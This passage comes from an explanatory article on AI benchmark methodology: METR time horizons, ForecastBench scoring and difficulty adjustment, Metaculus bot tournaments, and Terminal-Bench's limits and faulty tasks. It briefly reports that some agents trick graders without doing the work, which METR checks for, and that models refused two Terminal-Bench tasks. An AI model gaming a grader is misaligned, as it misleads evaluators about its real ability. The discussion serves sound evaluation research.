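METR's chart is still a good guide to which model is more capable, even where its minutes are misleading. When Nguyen and Fithian estimated the models' abilities without converting them into human time, the results matched METR's horizons almost perfectly after rescaling. The strongest models are also well past the flat stretch. But nobody knows whether difficulty keeps rising steadily for tasks longer than a day, and another flat stretch there would make horizons jump even if models had barely improved.

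A horizon also depends on whose working time is measured. On repairs to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. METR advises thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new employee or freelancer who doesn't know the project yet. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applies the method to mathematical programming puzzles, likewise treats a horizon as a summary of a single benchmark, dependent on the people and tasks chosen. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable kinds of work.

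### A handful of long tasks

With so few long tasks, two or three of them can change a result considerably. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, yet its horizon was 59 minutes. The model failed every task between two and four hours, a range with only six samples, mostly from hacking contests. A developer could have raised the horizon considerably just by training its model for such contests.

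Opus 4.6's horizon drops from 12 hours to about 7 if METR leaves out the 15% of tasks that are publicly available. Most of the difference came from five research-engineering tasks that reward gradual optimisation, which the model is good at in general. Leaked answers could also cause such a drop, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign of memorised solutions.

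METR agrees that the choice of tasks is the largest source of uncertainty, and replies that its intervals, which often span a factor of two in each direction, already include it. The intervals include only part of it, because the bootstrap redraws tasks from the existing suite. They reflect the luck of getting these tasks instead of similar ones, but not the kinds of work that METR left out. When METR (2026) enlarged the suite in January, it acknowledged that the new mix of tasks slightly changed what it was measuring.

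### Passing the tests and doing the job

Software grades nearly all of the tasks used to estimate the time horizons. Some agents trick the grader without doing the work, so METR searches the runs for signs of cheating, and human reviewers decide which runs to rescore. But an agent can also pass without cheating and still produce work that nobody would want.

In 2025 METR gave agents 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agents' code often worked but wasn't usable as written, because of missing tests, poor formatting or low quality. Because the study was small, METR warned against reading much into its exact numbers. A larger problem of the same kind appeared in March 2026. According to METR's *Notes*, project maintainers would have rejected about half of the agents' solutions that had passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark. Those agents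 had no chance to revise their work after feedback, though human programmers normally do.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap is far wider in practice. Faisal gives Naam's 80% horizons for real work inside the companies as about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam's METR-style estimates for the same models are 33 and 41 times as long, but Naam converted them from scores on the Epoch index, and METR did not measure them itself. Part of the gap may also come from differences in whose working time is measured. If the companies time their tasks by staff who already know the code, the 5- to 18-fold difference between contractors' and maintainers' times would account for much of it.

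A fixed factor like that can't explain Naam's other finding, that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend predicts. Kwa and colleagues, by contrast, had found in 2025 that models did worse on messier tasks but improved on them at a similar rate. Naam's evidence is more recent and comes from real work, but it covers only four months, in which METR's trend predicts little more than one doubling.

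## ForecastBench: comparing forecasters who answered different questions

METR can give the same programming task to each new model, but a forecasting question can't be reused once people know the answer. A person who made forecasts in 2024 and a model released in 2026 have usually answered different questions, so a fair comparison has to account for how hard each set of questions was.

ForecastBench is a benchmark that poses 500 new yes-or-no questions every two weeks and scores the answers as events unfold. Half are "dataset questions", such as whether an expected inflation rate will be higher in a year, which software generates from public data. The rest are "market questions", which come from prediction platforms where people bet on events or pool their estimates. One asked whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030.

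In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had probably caught up with superforecasters, people who had been exceptionally accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments. A system from Cassi AI became the first AI to rank above them on market questions. But the human forecasts dated from July 2024, when 39 superforecasters answered a single set of questions.

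The institute that runs the benchmark tested whether each leading system differed in accuracy from the superforecasters. The one-sided p-values were 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large in the same direction 41% of the time. A high p-value doesn't show that two forecasters are equally accurate, because with few enough questions almost any two would get one.

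The institute reasonably cautioned that the comparison with 2024 grows less reliable over time and that the results may shift as more questions resolve. It also cautioned that the results are more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead, because many confidence intervals overlap substantially.

### Why easy questions lower the Brier score

ForecastBench starts from the Brier score, which for one question is

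(f − o)²

Here f is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

Suppose that a share b of some kind of event comes true, and that a forecaster who knows nothing else always answers b. The average score is

b(1 − b)² + (1 − b)b² = b(1 − b)

| Share of events that come true | Score for always forecasting that share |
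|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 |
| 30% | 0.21 |
| 10% | 0.09 |
| 2% | 0.02 |

The superforecasters averaged 0.083 on the market questions from 2024 that have since resolved. Someone who answers "2%" to a long list of far-fetched questions could get a better score, 0.02, without any insight into any of them.

More generally, if an event's true probability is p, the expected score is

p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

Even a perfect forecaster's expected score includes the first term, which is the uncertainty of the event itself. The second term is the forecaster's own error. It is zero when f equals p, so forecasters do best by reporting what they believe. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper.

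Differences between forecasters can account for only a small part of the variation in scores. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) compared 12 forecasting methods that each answered the same 400 ForecastBench questions five times. Differences between questions accounted for 62.2% of the variance in scores, and differences between methods for 2.7%. The remaining 35.1% came from both chance variation between runs and some methods being better suited to some questions.

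The problem is worse when forecasters choose their own questions, because they tend to pick subjects they know or events they consider predictable, which improves their average. Bo, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *An IRT forecasting model*, studied a geopolitical tournament in which more than 4,300 people could skip any question, and about two thirds of the possible forecasts were missing. They adapted item response theory to Brier scores. Their skill estimates from the first three years predicted fourth-year Brier scores better than the raw scores from those years did.

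### Two adjustments for difficulty

ForecastBench uses a simpler method, which subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty from the Brier score. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, 2025) introduced this method, with a different estimate for each type of question.

For dataset questions the estimate comes from a two-way fixed effects model:

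score of forecaster i on question j = μ + αᵢ + γⱼ + error

μ is the overall average, αᵢ is how much worse than average the forecaster is, and γⱼ is how much harder than average the question is. The computer estimates both sets of effects together, as the Epoch index does with capability and difficulty, but with plain addition in place of the S-shaped curve.

An invented example shows how the adjustment can link two years:

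| Average Brier score | 2024 questions | 2026 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.10 | – |
| Older model | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| New model | – | 0.16 |

The superforecasters appear to lead the new model by 0.06. However, the older model scored 0.05 worse on the 2026 questions, so the method treats those questions as 0.05 harder. Subtracting 0.05 from the new model's score gives 0.11 on the 2024 scale, which reduces the superforecasters' lead to 0.01.

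The older model may also have done worse in 2026 because its knowledge was out of date. The new questions would then look harder than they were, and the new model would get too much credit. ForecastBench limits this problem by dropping models from the difficulty estimates once they are more than a year past the end of their training data. Linking 2024 to 2026 then takes more models, and each link adds some error. Bastani and colleagues acknowledged that the leading model already shared no questions with the superforecasters in 2025, so comparing them relied entirely on other models.

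Market questions on the main leaderboard need no such chain. Their difficulty is the squared error of the market's own price, m, on the day the forecasts are due:

adjusted score = (f − o)² − (m − o)²

A negative score means the forecaster did better than the market. Suppose the price implies a 20% chance and a forecaster says 30%. If the event happens, the adjusted score is 0.49 − 0.64 = −0.15, and if it doesn't, the score is 0.09 − 0.04 = +0.05. If the true chance is 20%, the score averages +0.01, a small penalty for moving away from the right price. If the true chance is 30%, it averages −0.01.

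In general, the expected adjusted score is (f − p)² − (m − p)². The uncertainty of the event cancels out, much as the luck of the cards does in poker, because an outcome that surprises the forecaster usually surprises the market too. Unlike the poker correction, the amount subtracted does not average to zero, because it includes the market's own mistakes. The adjusted score therefore measures skill relative to the market. If prediction markets have become more accurate since 2024, beating them by a given margin is harder now, and the superforecasters' old margin makes them look better than they would against today's markets.

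The mix of questions can still affect scores after the adjustment. Dominus (2026) recalculated ForecastBench's market scores from its public data in the forum post *The Copier Line* and found that the average forecaster did best relative to the market on questions where the price was near 50%. The humans had more questions priced in the middle of the range than the AI systems did, but correcting for this difference moved the humans' adjusted score by a negligible 0.0006.

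### An index with a moving reference point

Squared probabilities are hard to interpret, so since March 2026 the leaderboard has shown the Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define as

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

Perfect foresight scores 100 on the index, and always answering 50% scores 50. The index is not the percentage of questions a forecaster gets right. A forecaster who gives 51% to every event that happens and 49% to every event that doesn't scores only 51, despite being on the right side of 50% every time.

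Kučinskas and colleagues first wrote that the index was strictly proper, but corrected the claim after readers objected. On a single question, the index equals 100 × (1 − |f − o|). If an event has a 70% chance, an honest forecast of 70% earns 58 points on average, while a forecast of 100% earns 70. ForecastBench removes most of this incentive to exaggerate by averaging the Brier scores over hundreds of questions before taking the square root.

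The adjusted market scores need one more step because they can be negative. ForecastBench adds back C, the market's mean squared error over all resolved market questions:

market index = 100 × (1 − √(adjusted score + C))

C changes whenever more questions resolve. On the 57 market questions from July 2024 that had resolved by August 2026, the superforecasters scored 0.0830 and the market 0.1003, so their adjusted score was −0.0173. It had hardly moved since April, but their index had:

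| | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Market's mean squared error, C | 0.0561 | 0.0769 |
| Superforecasters' adjusted score | −0.0173 | −0.0173 |
| Sum of the two | 0.0388 | 0.0596 |
| Superforecasters' index | 80.3 | 75.6 |
| Index of the market price itself | 76.3 | 72.3 |

The humans lost almost five points even though their forecasts hadn't changed. The question pool had become harder, meaning the market's average error across all resolved questions was larger.

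The same change hid much of the AI systems' improvement. In April the best AI entry had a market index of 75.8, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. In August Cassi's system had 76.6, an apparent gain of less than a point. But in the scores before conversion to the index, the best AI went from about 0.002 worse than the market price to 0.022 better. A change in C affects everyone on the leaderboard, so it can't alter their order and doesn't explain how an AI system passed the superforecasters.

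### What copying the price is worth

Both the superforecasters and the AI systems on the main leaderboard saw a market price with each market question. It was the price on the day the question set was built, typically ten days before forecasts were due. An index of 72 looks well above the 50 for always answering 50%, but a forecaster who submitted the market price on the due date would have scored slightly more in August 2026:

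100 × (1 − √0.0769) ≈ 72.3

Copying the older price from the prompt would have scored slightly lower. On the 3,175 questions with both prices known, the older price had a mean squared error of 0.0843 and the newer one 0.0767. Adding the difference to C gives an index of 70.9. Dominus argues that the leaderboard should mark this as the score a forecaster gets by adding nothing to the information in the prompt.

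Some models did little more than follow the market prices in their prompts. Bastani and colleagues noticed in 2025 that GPT-4.5 led the AI systems on market questions even though newer models had joined the benchmark. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given, and in 26 of 122 cases it submitted the exact price.

Other models did worse than if they had copied the price. ForecastBench runs its own models both with and without the price, and their median index was 68.1 with it and 51.5 without it. Seeing the price therefore raised the median by more than 16 points, but the models' changes to it left them almost 3 points below the 70.9 they would have scored by copying it. On the published leaderboard, 204 of the 273 entries scored 70.9 or less.

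A forecast close to the market price may be copied or independent. An AI system with web access can look up the current price, but a good independent forecaster will often arrive at a probability close to the price in a good market. The superforecasters also used the price, and one wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

### Testing 527 entries at once

Dominus also tested whether any of 527 entries, each with at least 50 resolved market questions, had beaten the market. Dominus redrew each entry's questions 2,000 times to see how much its average adjusted score might have varied by luck.

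With this many tests, some entries will appear to beat the market by chance. If all 527 were exactly as good as the market, about 26 would beat it at the one-sided 5% level. Picking the best of them would also introduce the winner's curse.

The usual remedy is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false discoveries among all the discoveries announced, here to 5%. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th with

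(k / 527) × 5%

It then finds the last p-value in the list that is below its own threshold, and accepts that result and every result with a smaller p-value. The threshold rises from 0.0095% (about 1 in 10,500) for the first entry to almost 1% for the hundredth, because a hundred low p-values are much less likely to be mostly luck than one is.

After this correction, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market and none were significantly better. Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) came closest to being significantly better. A p-value of 0.004 would have been significant only if at least 43 entries had done that well.

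The result for winners depends on testing for winners and losers separately. In a single two-sided procedure, the hundreds of clear losers would raise the threshold to about 4%, and both Cassi's system and the superforecasters would pass. Separate tests are better here because the single procedure would produce more than 440 discoveries. A 5% limit allows about 22 of them to be false, and the only two winners could easily be among those.

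The test compared the 442 with the price on the due date, which was ten days newer than the price in their prompts, so Dominus isn't quite right to describe them as doing worse than the price they were given. Some of them may have improved on the older price, though an entry could have done that just by looking up the newer one.

The post argues that the uncorrected p-values for Cassi's system and the superforecasters are worth considering because other people had singled both out weeks earlier. This is fair for the superforecasters, who were the human reference from the start. It is less convincing for Cassi's system, which the Forecasting Research Institute singled out because it topped the leaderboard, a ranking based largely on the same data. Questions that resolved after July would give Cassi's system a cleaner test.

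Murphy got a similar result without waiting for events to resolve, which can take months or years, as *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out. Murphy used 400 questions from late 2025 whose answers were already known and filtered later information out of the agents' web searches, though an audit found that 1.5% of the remaining search results still contained some. On the 200 market questions, the market price alone had an index of 81.5, Cassi's system at the time had 82.0, and Murphy's own agent had 83.8. Neither system's lead over the price was significant. On dataset questions, where the baseline was only a historical base rate, Murphy's agent led by a clearly significant 4.5 points.

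A system can match superforecasters without improving on the market price it was given, since two forecasters who both copied the price would get the same score. On the August figures, Cassi's system and the superforecasters each did somewhat better than the market, subject to the doubts just described, and their scores were one index point apart. If their errors are independent, their published intervals imply a 95% interval of roughly five points either side of that gap, so either could be well ahead of the other on market questions.

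### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions to governments and businesses, disputes the parity claim. It has a financial interest in the outcome, but several of its criticisms concern facts about the design that anyone can check.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, published a week after the July claim, objects that AI systems keep improving while the human forecasts stay the same. This objection depends on flaws in the difficulty adjustment, because an old human score would still be a fair standard if the adjustment worked perfectly. The institute concedes that the adjustment becomes less reliable with time.

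The company also says that the superforecasters worked largely alone and had little chance to update their forecasts. It counts about eight of them per question, whereas even its smallest commercial projects use at least 16, who also discuss the question and revise their answers. Good Judgment cites a randomised trial in which teams consistently outperformed individuals. The July result is therefore weak evidence of how well superforecasters perform at their best. However, the human figure is the median of a group's forecasts, which is usually more accurate than a typical member's forecast, so the AI systems faced a harder standard than a single superforecaster.

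A more serious objection is that AI developers have had more chance to prepare. As Good Judgment pointed out in April, they now know the templates and data sources behind the dataset questions, which make up half of the overall score, whereas the superforecasters were seeing them for the first time in 2024. Good Judgment adds that some market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are similar to the dataset questions and unlike the messy political problems its clients bring.

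In the same article, the company dismissed an earlier sign of parity. Four Google DeepMind models had ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard in March, but three had dropped below them by April as more questions resolved, which is what usually happens to lucky early leaders. By July, however, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on that leaderboard, which covers only dataset questions, so luck is now a much weaker explanation.

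Good Judgment's best outside evidence is a Financial Times test of forecasts for the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. Good Judgment reports that superforecasters beat the market, while an AI system only matched it. According to the system's written reasoning for one meeting, it relied heavily on market-based trackers. The Federal Reserve has eight scheduled meetings a year, so the test can't have covered many more than a dozen decisions.

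Good Judgment has since published its own comparison, which included no AI systems. *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) gives the company's superforecasters a Brier score of 0.086 on 16 races, compared with 0.101 for the prediction market Polymarket, assuming the Democrat wins the undecided race in Alaska. About 40% of the lead comes from Iowa, where the superforecasters gave the winner a 52% chance and Polymarket gave 43%. They also gave Democrats a higher chance than Polymarket did in Kansas, Ohio and Michigan, and Democrats won all three. One correct judgement about the national mood could explain all of these results, so the 16 races provide much less evidence than 16 unrelated questions would.

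The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026 to replace the 2024 forecasts. It had published no results by early December.

### Professionals and bots on the same questions

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, doesn't need to adjust for difficulty because it gives people and AI systems the same questions. In its FutureEval tournaments, developers enter forecasting bots, and ten professional forecasters with strong records on the site answer a random subset of the bots' questions. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the tournament that ran from January to April 2026, in which the bots and the professionals both answered 99 scored questions.

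The professionals had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts, which addresses Good Judgment's complaint about people working alone. The bots could not copy the professionals' answers because they could not see them. The bots forecast during the last hour and a half of the three days, so they may sometimes have had slightly newer information.

Metaculus combined the ten professionals into one team and the ten best bots into another. It chose the bots by their results on the other 198 questions, which only bots had answered. Choosing them by their results on the questions both groups answered would have favored bots that had been lucky on those questions.

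For a question that resolves yes, the head-to-head score is

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

If the bots gave the event 60% and the professionals gave it 50%, the bots score +18. A score of zero means both teams did equally well.

| Tournament | Bots' average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
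| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | about −6.5 to 6 |

The summer figures come from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, which Metaculus published on 1 December. The summer two-sided p-value of 0.935 implies the interval in the table. The spring one-sided p-value was 0.247.

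The professionals were ahead in all six tournaments, but their lead in 2026 was too small to distinguish from luck. The improvement since 2025 is real, because the intervals for the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026 are far apart. The change from spring to summer could easily be due to chance, and the summer estimate is less precise than the spring one.

These results are better evidence of near-parity than ForecastBench's p-values, because they limit how large the remaining gap could be. At the bottom of the spring interval, the professionals' probabilities for what happened would be about 5% higher than the bots', for example 63% where the bots gave 60%. This limit applies to short-range questions, since all the questions resolved within a few months.

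The comparison also depends on which bots are in the team. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1 against the professionals. When forecasters were ranked individually, four of the ten professionals finished ahead of every bot. Professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, concluded in November that AI forecasters now equal or beat top human performance, citing the July ForecastBench claim and another Metaculus contest, the Metaculus Cup. In late August, AI systems held five of the top ten places in the summer Cup, according to de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*. (De Neufville works with Preseen, which makes AI forecasters.)

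Cup rankings are harder to interpret than the head-to-head scores because entrants can choose how many questions to answer. *AI Forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus' own bots came 33rd in the spring Cup against 1,130 people, which put it in the top 3%. But only 54 forecasters answered more than three quarters of the questions, and they included all 32 who finished ahead of the bot, so 33rd place was below the middle of that group.

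## Terminal-Bench: how computing resources and faulty tasks move scores

Metaculus made its comparison fair by asking people and bots the same questions. Giving agents the same task isn't enough when they work on a computer, because the computer also affects the result. Terminal-Bench is a benchmark in which agents do jobs by typing commands, such as building the core of the Linux operating system from source code or fitting curves to laboratory data. Each task comes with a container (an isolated software environment that works like a separate computer), a reference solution that people have checked, and tests that grade the agent's work. The benchmark launched in May 2025, and version 2.0 followed that November with 89 tasks.

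Each task also has limits on memory, processors and time. Of the 30 tasks labeled "hard" in version 2.0, twelve allow 15 minutes, ten allow 30 minutes, seven allow an hour and one allows two hours, according to *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026). When time runs out, the tests run on whatever the agent has left behind, which usually fails them.

### Crashes, delays and heavier methods

An agent can use little memory on average and still hit its memory limit. *AgentCgroup* (2026) recorded changes in memory use of up to 2.9 gigabytes within one second, and 98.5% of the bursts came while an agent was using a tool, such as to run tests or install software. If the container shuts down during a peak, it can end a run that was going well.

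Delays outside the agent's control also count against its time limit. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) found that evaluators who run several tasks at once split the network connection between them, which slows the downloads that nearly every task needs. Slow responses from the model provider use up time too. Removing the memory and time limits from version 2.0 raised the share of tasks solved on one try by about 5 to 10 points. Most of the gain came from a handful of tasks, five of which the paper names. Each task is worth about 1.1 points, so five tasks that went from certain failure to certain success would add about 5.6.

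This gain has two causes. A little spare memory and time prevents crashes in solutions that should have fitted within the limits, while a lot more lets agents succeed with methods that need more resources. In a data analysis task, for example, an agent with little memory has to write economical code, but one with plenty can install a large software library and load all the data at once. Both solutions pass the tests, but only the first shows that the agent can work within tight limits. Evaluators should therefore provide enough memory and time to prevent crashes that would hit any sensible solution. Whether they should provide more depends on whether the test is meant to measure economical use of resources.

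Evaluators must also decide how to handle runs that break for other reasons. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) excluded about 27% of runs from its failure analysis because of crashed containers, login errors, provider interruptions and similar faults. This is fair if the faults are random, but if an agent's heavy memory use crashes the container, excluding the run hides a real weakness.

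### More time on the clock

In September 2025, an entry from OpenBlock Labs appeared to take first place on the leaderboard, but the company had set the time limit for every task to 30 minutes, when most tasks at the time allowed five. This lengthened the limit for 75 tasks and shortened it for three, according to Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025). The organisers withdrew the score, and OpenBlock Labs resubmitted with the correct limits and still came first.

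Extra time can matter much more when a harness is slow. Buchanan and colleagues compared Codex, OpenAI's own harness, with Terminus-2, a simple harness that Terminal-Bench provides as a common baseline. At the standard time limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher with Codex, and the smaller GPT-5.4 mini about 30 points higher. When the researchers allowed 32 times as long, the gap closed for GPT-5.4 and shrank to 5 points for GPT-5.4 mini. They conclude that most of the difference was in speed rather than capability. Speed is still an advantage for someone who needs an answer within 15 minutes.

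At the standard limits, more than half of failed runs ended in a timeout, though the share varied by harness, from 18% with Google's to 68% with Claude Code. A timeout doesn't show that the agent was close to finishing. On a related benchmark with a 90-minute limit, *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) reports that 79% of unresolved runs ran out of time, but that those runs earned an average partial credit of only 0.10 to 0.35 out of 1, depending on the model. Buchanan and colleagues found that every agent they tested left some tasks unsolved even with 32 times the standard limit, and that few of the remaining failures were timeouts except among the smallest models.

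### Twenty-eight faulty tasks

Buchanan and colleagues found faults in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, although people and language models had checked the tasks carefully before release. They had one AI agent collect each task's files, the logs of earlier runs and complaints from users. An auditing agent looked for faults and proposed repairs, and a checking agent ran the reference solution and challenged the auditor's conclusions. The benchmark's maintainers made the final decisions. Their review was needed, since the paper's accuracy figures imply that the agents flagged 35 tasks, only 20 of which were among the 28 that the maintainers repaired.

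In 16 of the 28 tasks, the instructions and the tests disagreed. The tests for one database task required the agent to leave the database file unchanged down to the last byte, but the instructions didn't mention this. Twelve tasks had drifted, meaning that they relied on software or websites that had changed since release. The first version of the benchmark had a similar problem with a task about downloading a YouTube video. A solution that worked one day might fail the next because YouTube kept changing its defences against bots, as Merrill and Shaw (2025), in *Introducing Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harbor*, explained. Eight tasks had unsuitable settings or limits too tight for a correct solution to run reliably. (Some tasks had more than one kind of fault.)

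The repaired version, 2.1, came out in May 2026. Pass rates averaged over all the agents changed a great deal on a few tasks:

| Task | Version 2.0 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| polyglot-c-py | 5% | 80% |
| caffe-cifar-10 | 5% | 69% |
| polyglot-rust-c | 5% | 67% |
| torch-tensor-parallelism | 15% | 67% |
| sam-cell-seg | 0% | 53% |
| overfull-hbox | 53% | 37% |

On the first five, the old tests had often rejected valid solutions. Pass rates fell on ten tasks, most on overfull-hbox. Its setup was broken, so the old tests had no correct answer to compare against and accepted wrong ones.

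The repairs did not remove the effect of tight limits. The five tasks that models could solve reliably without limits are all among the 28 repaired tasks, but agents still passed four of them only 2% to 18% of the time in version 2.1. The maintainers had lengthened the time limit for only one of the five. Their rule was to set limits at no less than 1.5 times what the reference solution and the tests needed, so that both would run reliably. A valid solution by another method may need more.

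Repairs also involve choices about what the task should test. The Chinese developer Z.ai had published its own repaired version earlier and adjusted the containers to suit Claude Code, for example by installing a program that the harness crashed without. Z.ai reported that these container changes alone raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%. Where instructions and tests disagreed, Z.ai rewrote the instructions to state what the tests checked. Version 2.1 more often changed the tests to accept any correct solution, since stating what the grader expects can give away part of the answer.

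Comparisons can be unfair when a developer privately repairs a benchmark. According to the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), the developer of the Laguna coding models patched some containers and tests in its coding benchmarks, which include Terminal-Bench 2.0, but took most rival models' scores from their developers' announcements. The Laguna models may therefore have had a slightly easier test than those rivals.

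### Why the order mostly survived

Buchanan, Linderman and Re reported in the ICML conference version of the audit, also titled *Benchmarks as Software*, that the repairs raised scores by up to 12 points across 19 combinations of model and harness, while the ranking stayed stable. According to the full paper, no combination moved more than three places, and the rank correlation between the old and new results was 0.958.

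A task that no agent can pass lowers every agent's score by the same 1.1 points. Repairing it restores those points to every agent that can do the task, and raising every score by the same amount does not change the ranking. The average pass rates imply that the repairs raised scores by about 4.2 points overall, and 3.4 of those points came from the first five tasks in the table.

Agents that were already ahead mostly gained more from the repairs. Of the 28 repaired tasks, 19 were labelled "hard", so agents that rarely solve hard tasks had little to gain. The two weakest agents lost accuracy. When the strongest agents gain most, the gaps between agents widen and their order stays the same.

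Two agents swap places only if their gains differ by more than the original gap between their scores, so swaps happen most easily when the scores are close. Claude Opus 4.6 with Claude Code had the largest gain, 12.1 points according to Terminal-Bench (2026), and climbed three places. A rank correlation of 0.958 is also compatible with many small moves. With 19 entries, it is what we would get if twelve moved two places each and the rest stayed where they were. Some of the moves would probably have happened without any repairs, since scores vary from one set of runs to the next.

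### Generous limits in version 4.0

Version 3.0 introduced 74 harder tasks in July 2026, and version 4.0 revised them a month later. To set the new limits, Terminal-Bench ran the tasks with far more memory, processing power and time than usual, then chose reasonable settings that did not affect the final scores. The method came from an Anthropic study showing that the computing setup alone can change coding agents' scores. Every task now allows eight hours, and leading models rarely or never run out of time.

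The team also fixed 19 tasks and removed eight. Two of the eight were too easy for current models, models refused to do two more, two had solutions in public, and two had quality or compatibility problems that the team could not resolve. These scores come from the launch of Terminal-Bench 3.0 and from Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0*, a page by one of the project's partners:

| Model | Version 3.0 | Version 4.0 |
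|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.4% | 37.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 33.8% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 21.1% | 23.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 20.8% | 21.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 14.6% | 12.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 14.3% | 17.3% |

The broad order again stayed the same, but Fable 5 went from just behind GPT-5.6 Sol to 7 points ahead. Longer limits, different tasks, chance and possibly different effort settings could all have contributed. Separating their effects would require experiments that change one of these at a time.

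Buchanan and colleagues prefer to base time limits on the reference solution and then test how scores respond to more time, because limits tuned to current agents may not suit future ones. Sonnet 5 already runs out of time on some tasks. But the generous limits in version 4.0 seem better for measuring what models can do, because they prevent most accidental failures and evaluators can report efficiency separately. On Snorkel AI's leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol both solve 58.2% of tasks, but the full evaluation cost about $3,300 for Astra and $600 for Sol. A short time limit would have let that difference in efficiency affect the pass rates.

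Users can now tell from the version number whether old results still count. When the first number changes, as it did for 4.0, agents have to attempt the changed tasks again. When the second number changes, only the grading has changed. Since version 3.0, the benchmark has saved the files each agent produces and graded them in a separate container, so evaluators can regrade old work without paying for new runs. A change in the third number does not affect results.

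### Comparing two agents task by task

On the version 2.1 leaderboard from Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.5 with Codex is first at 83.4% ± 2.2, and Claude Fable 5 with Claude Code is second at 83.1% ± 2.0. With the common Terminus-2 harness the order is reversed, at 80.4% for Fable 5 and 78.2% for GPT-5.5. To judge whether gaps of this size mean anything, an evaluator should compare the two agents on each task and then average the differences. Suppose agents A and B each make five runs at six tasks:

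| Task | A's passes | B's passes | A's lead in pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 points |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 20 points |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 20 points |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 40 points |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 points |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 points |
| Average | 60% | 47% | 13 points |

The standard error of the average lead is the standard deviation of the six differences divided by √6, which is 6.7 points. If the agents had attempted separate sets of tasks that varied just as much in difficulty, the standard error would be 23 points, because one agent might have drawn easier tasks. Pairing removes the effect of this variation because both agents attempt the same tasks. A's lead is still not statistically significant. With only six tasks, it would have to be at least about 2.6 standard errors to be significant.

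When each agent has only one run per task, McNemar's test does a similar job by ignoring the tasks on which both agents passed or both failed. If A alone solved a tasks and B alone solved b, the test statistic is

(|a − b| − 1)² / (a + b)

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. If A alone solves 12 of the 89 tasks and B alone solves 5, the statistic is 36/17, or 2.1. A's lead of 8 points could easily be luck.

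Repeated runs of one task are not independent, so the calculation has to keep them together. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, had GPT-4o with web search answer 53 questions 64 times each. Treating the 3,392 answers as independent would give a 95% margin of ±1.4 points. The paper's published margin, which allows for the choice of questions, is ±8.7. The paper gives both formulas, but the one to use has the same form as Miller's in the first section:

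variance of the average score = σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nT)

Here n is the number of tasks, T is the number of runs per task, σ_b² is the variance between tasks in the agent's chance of success, and σ_w² is the variance between runs of the same task. If σ_b² is five times σ_w², running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running ten tasks 40 times each, though both take 400 runs.

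A bootstrap like METR's can also compare two agents, if each redraw keeps all the runs of a task together and recalculates the gap between the agents. For 26 entries on the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard in August 2026, this method separates about three quarters of the 325 pairs, after a correction for the number of comparisons. It separates only one of the 25 pairs of entries ranked next to each other. The entries in the other 24 pairs may also differ, but 89 tasks are too few to tell them apart.

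### The intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures how much of the variation in results comes from differences between groups rather than differences within them. When the groups are tasks, it is

ICC = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²)

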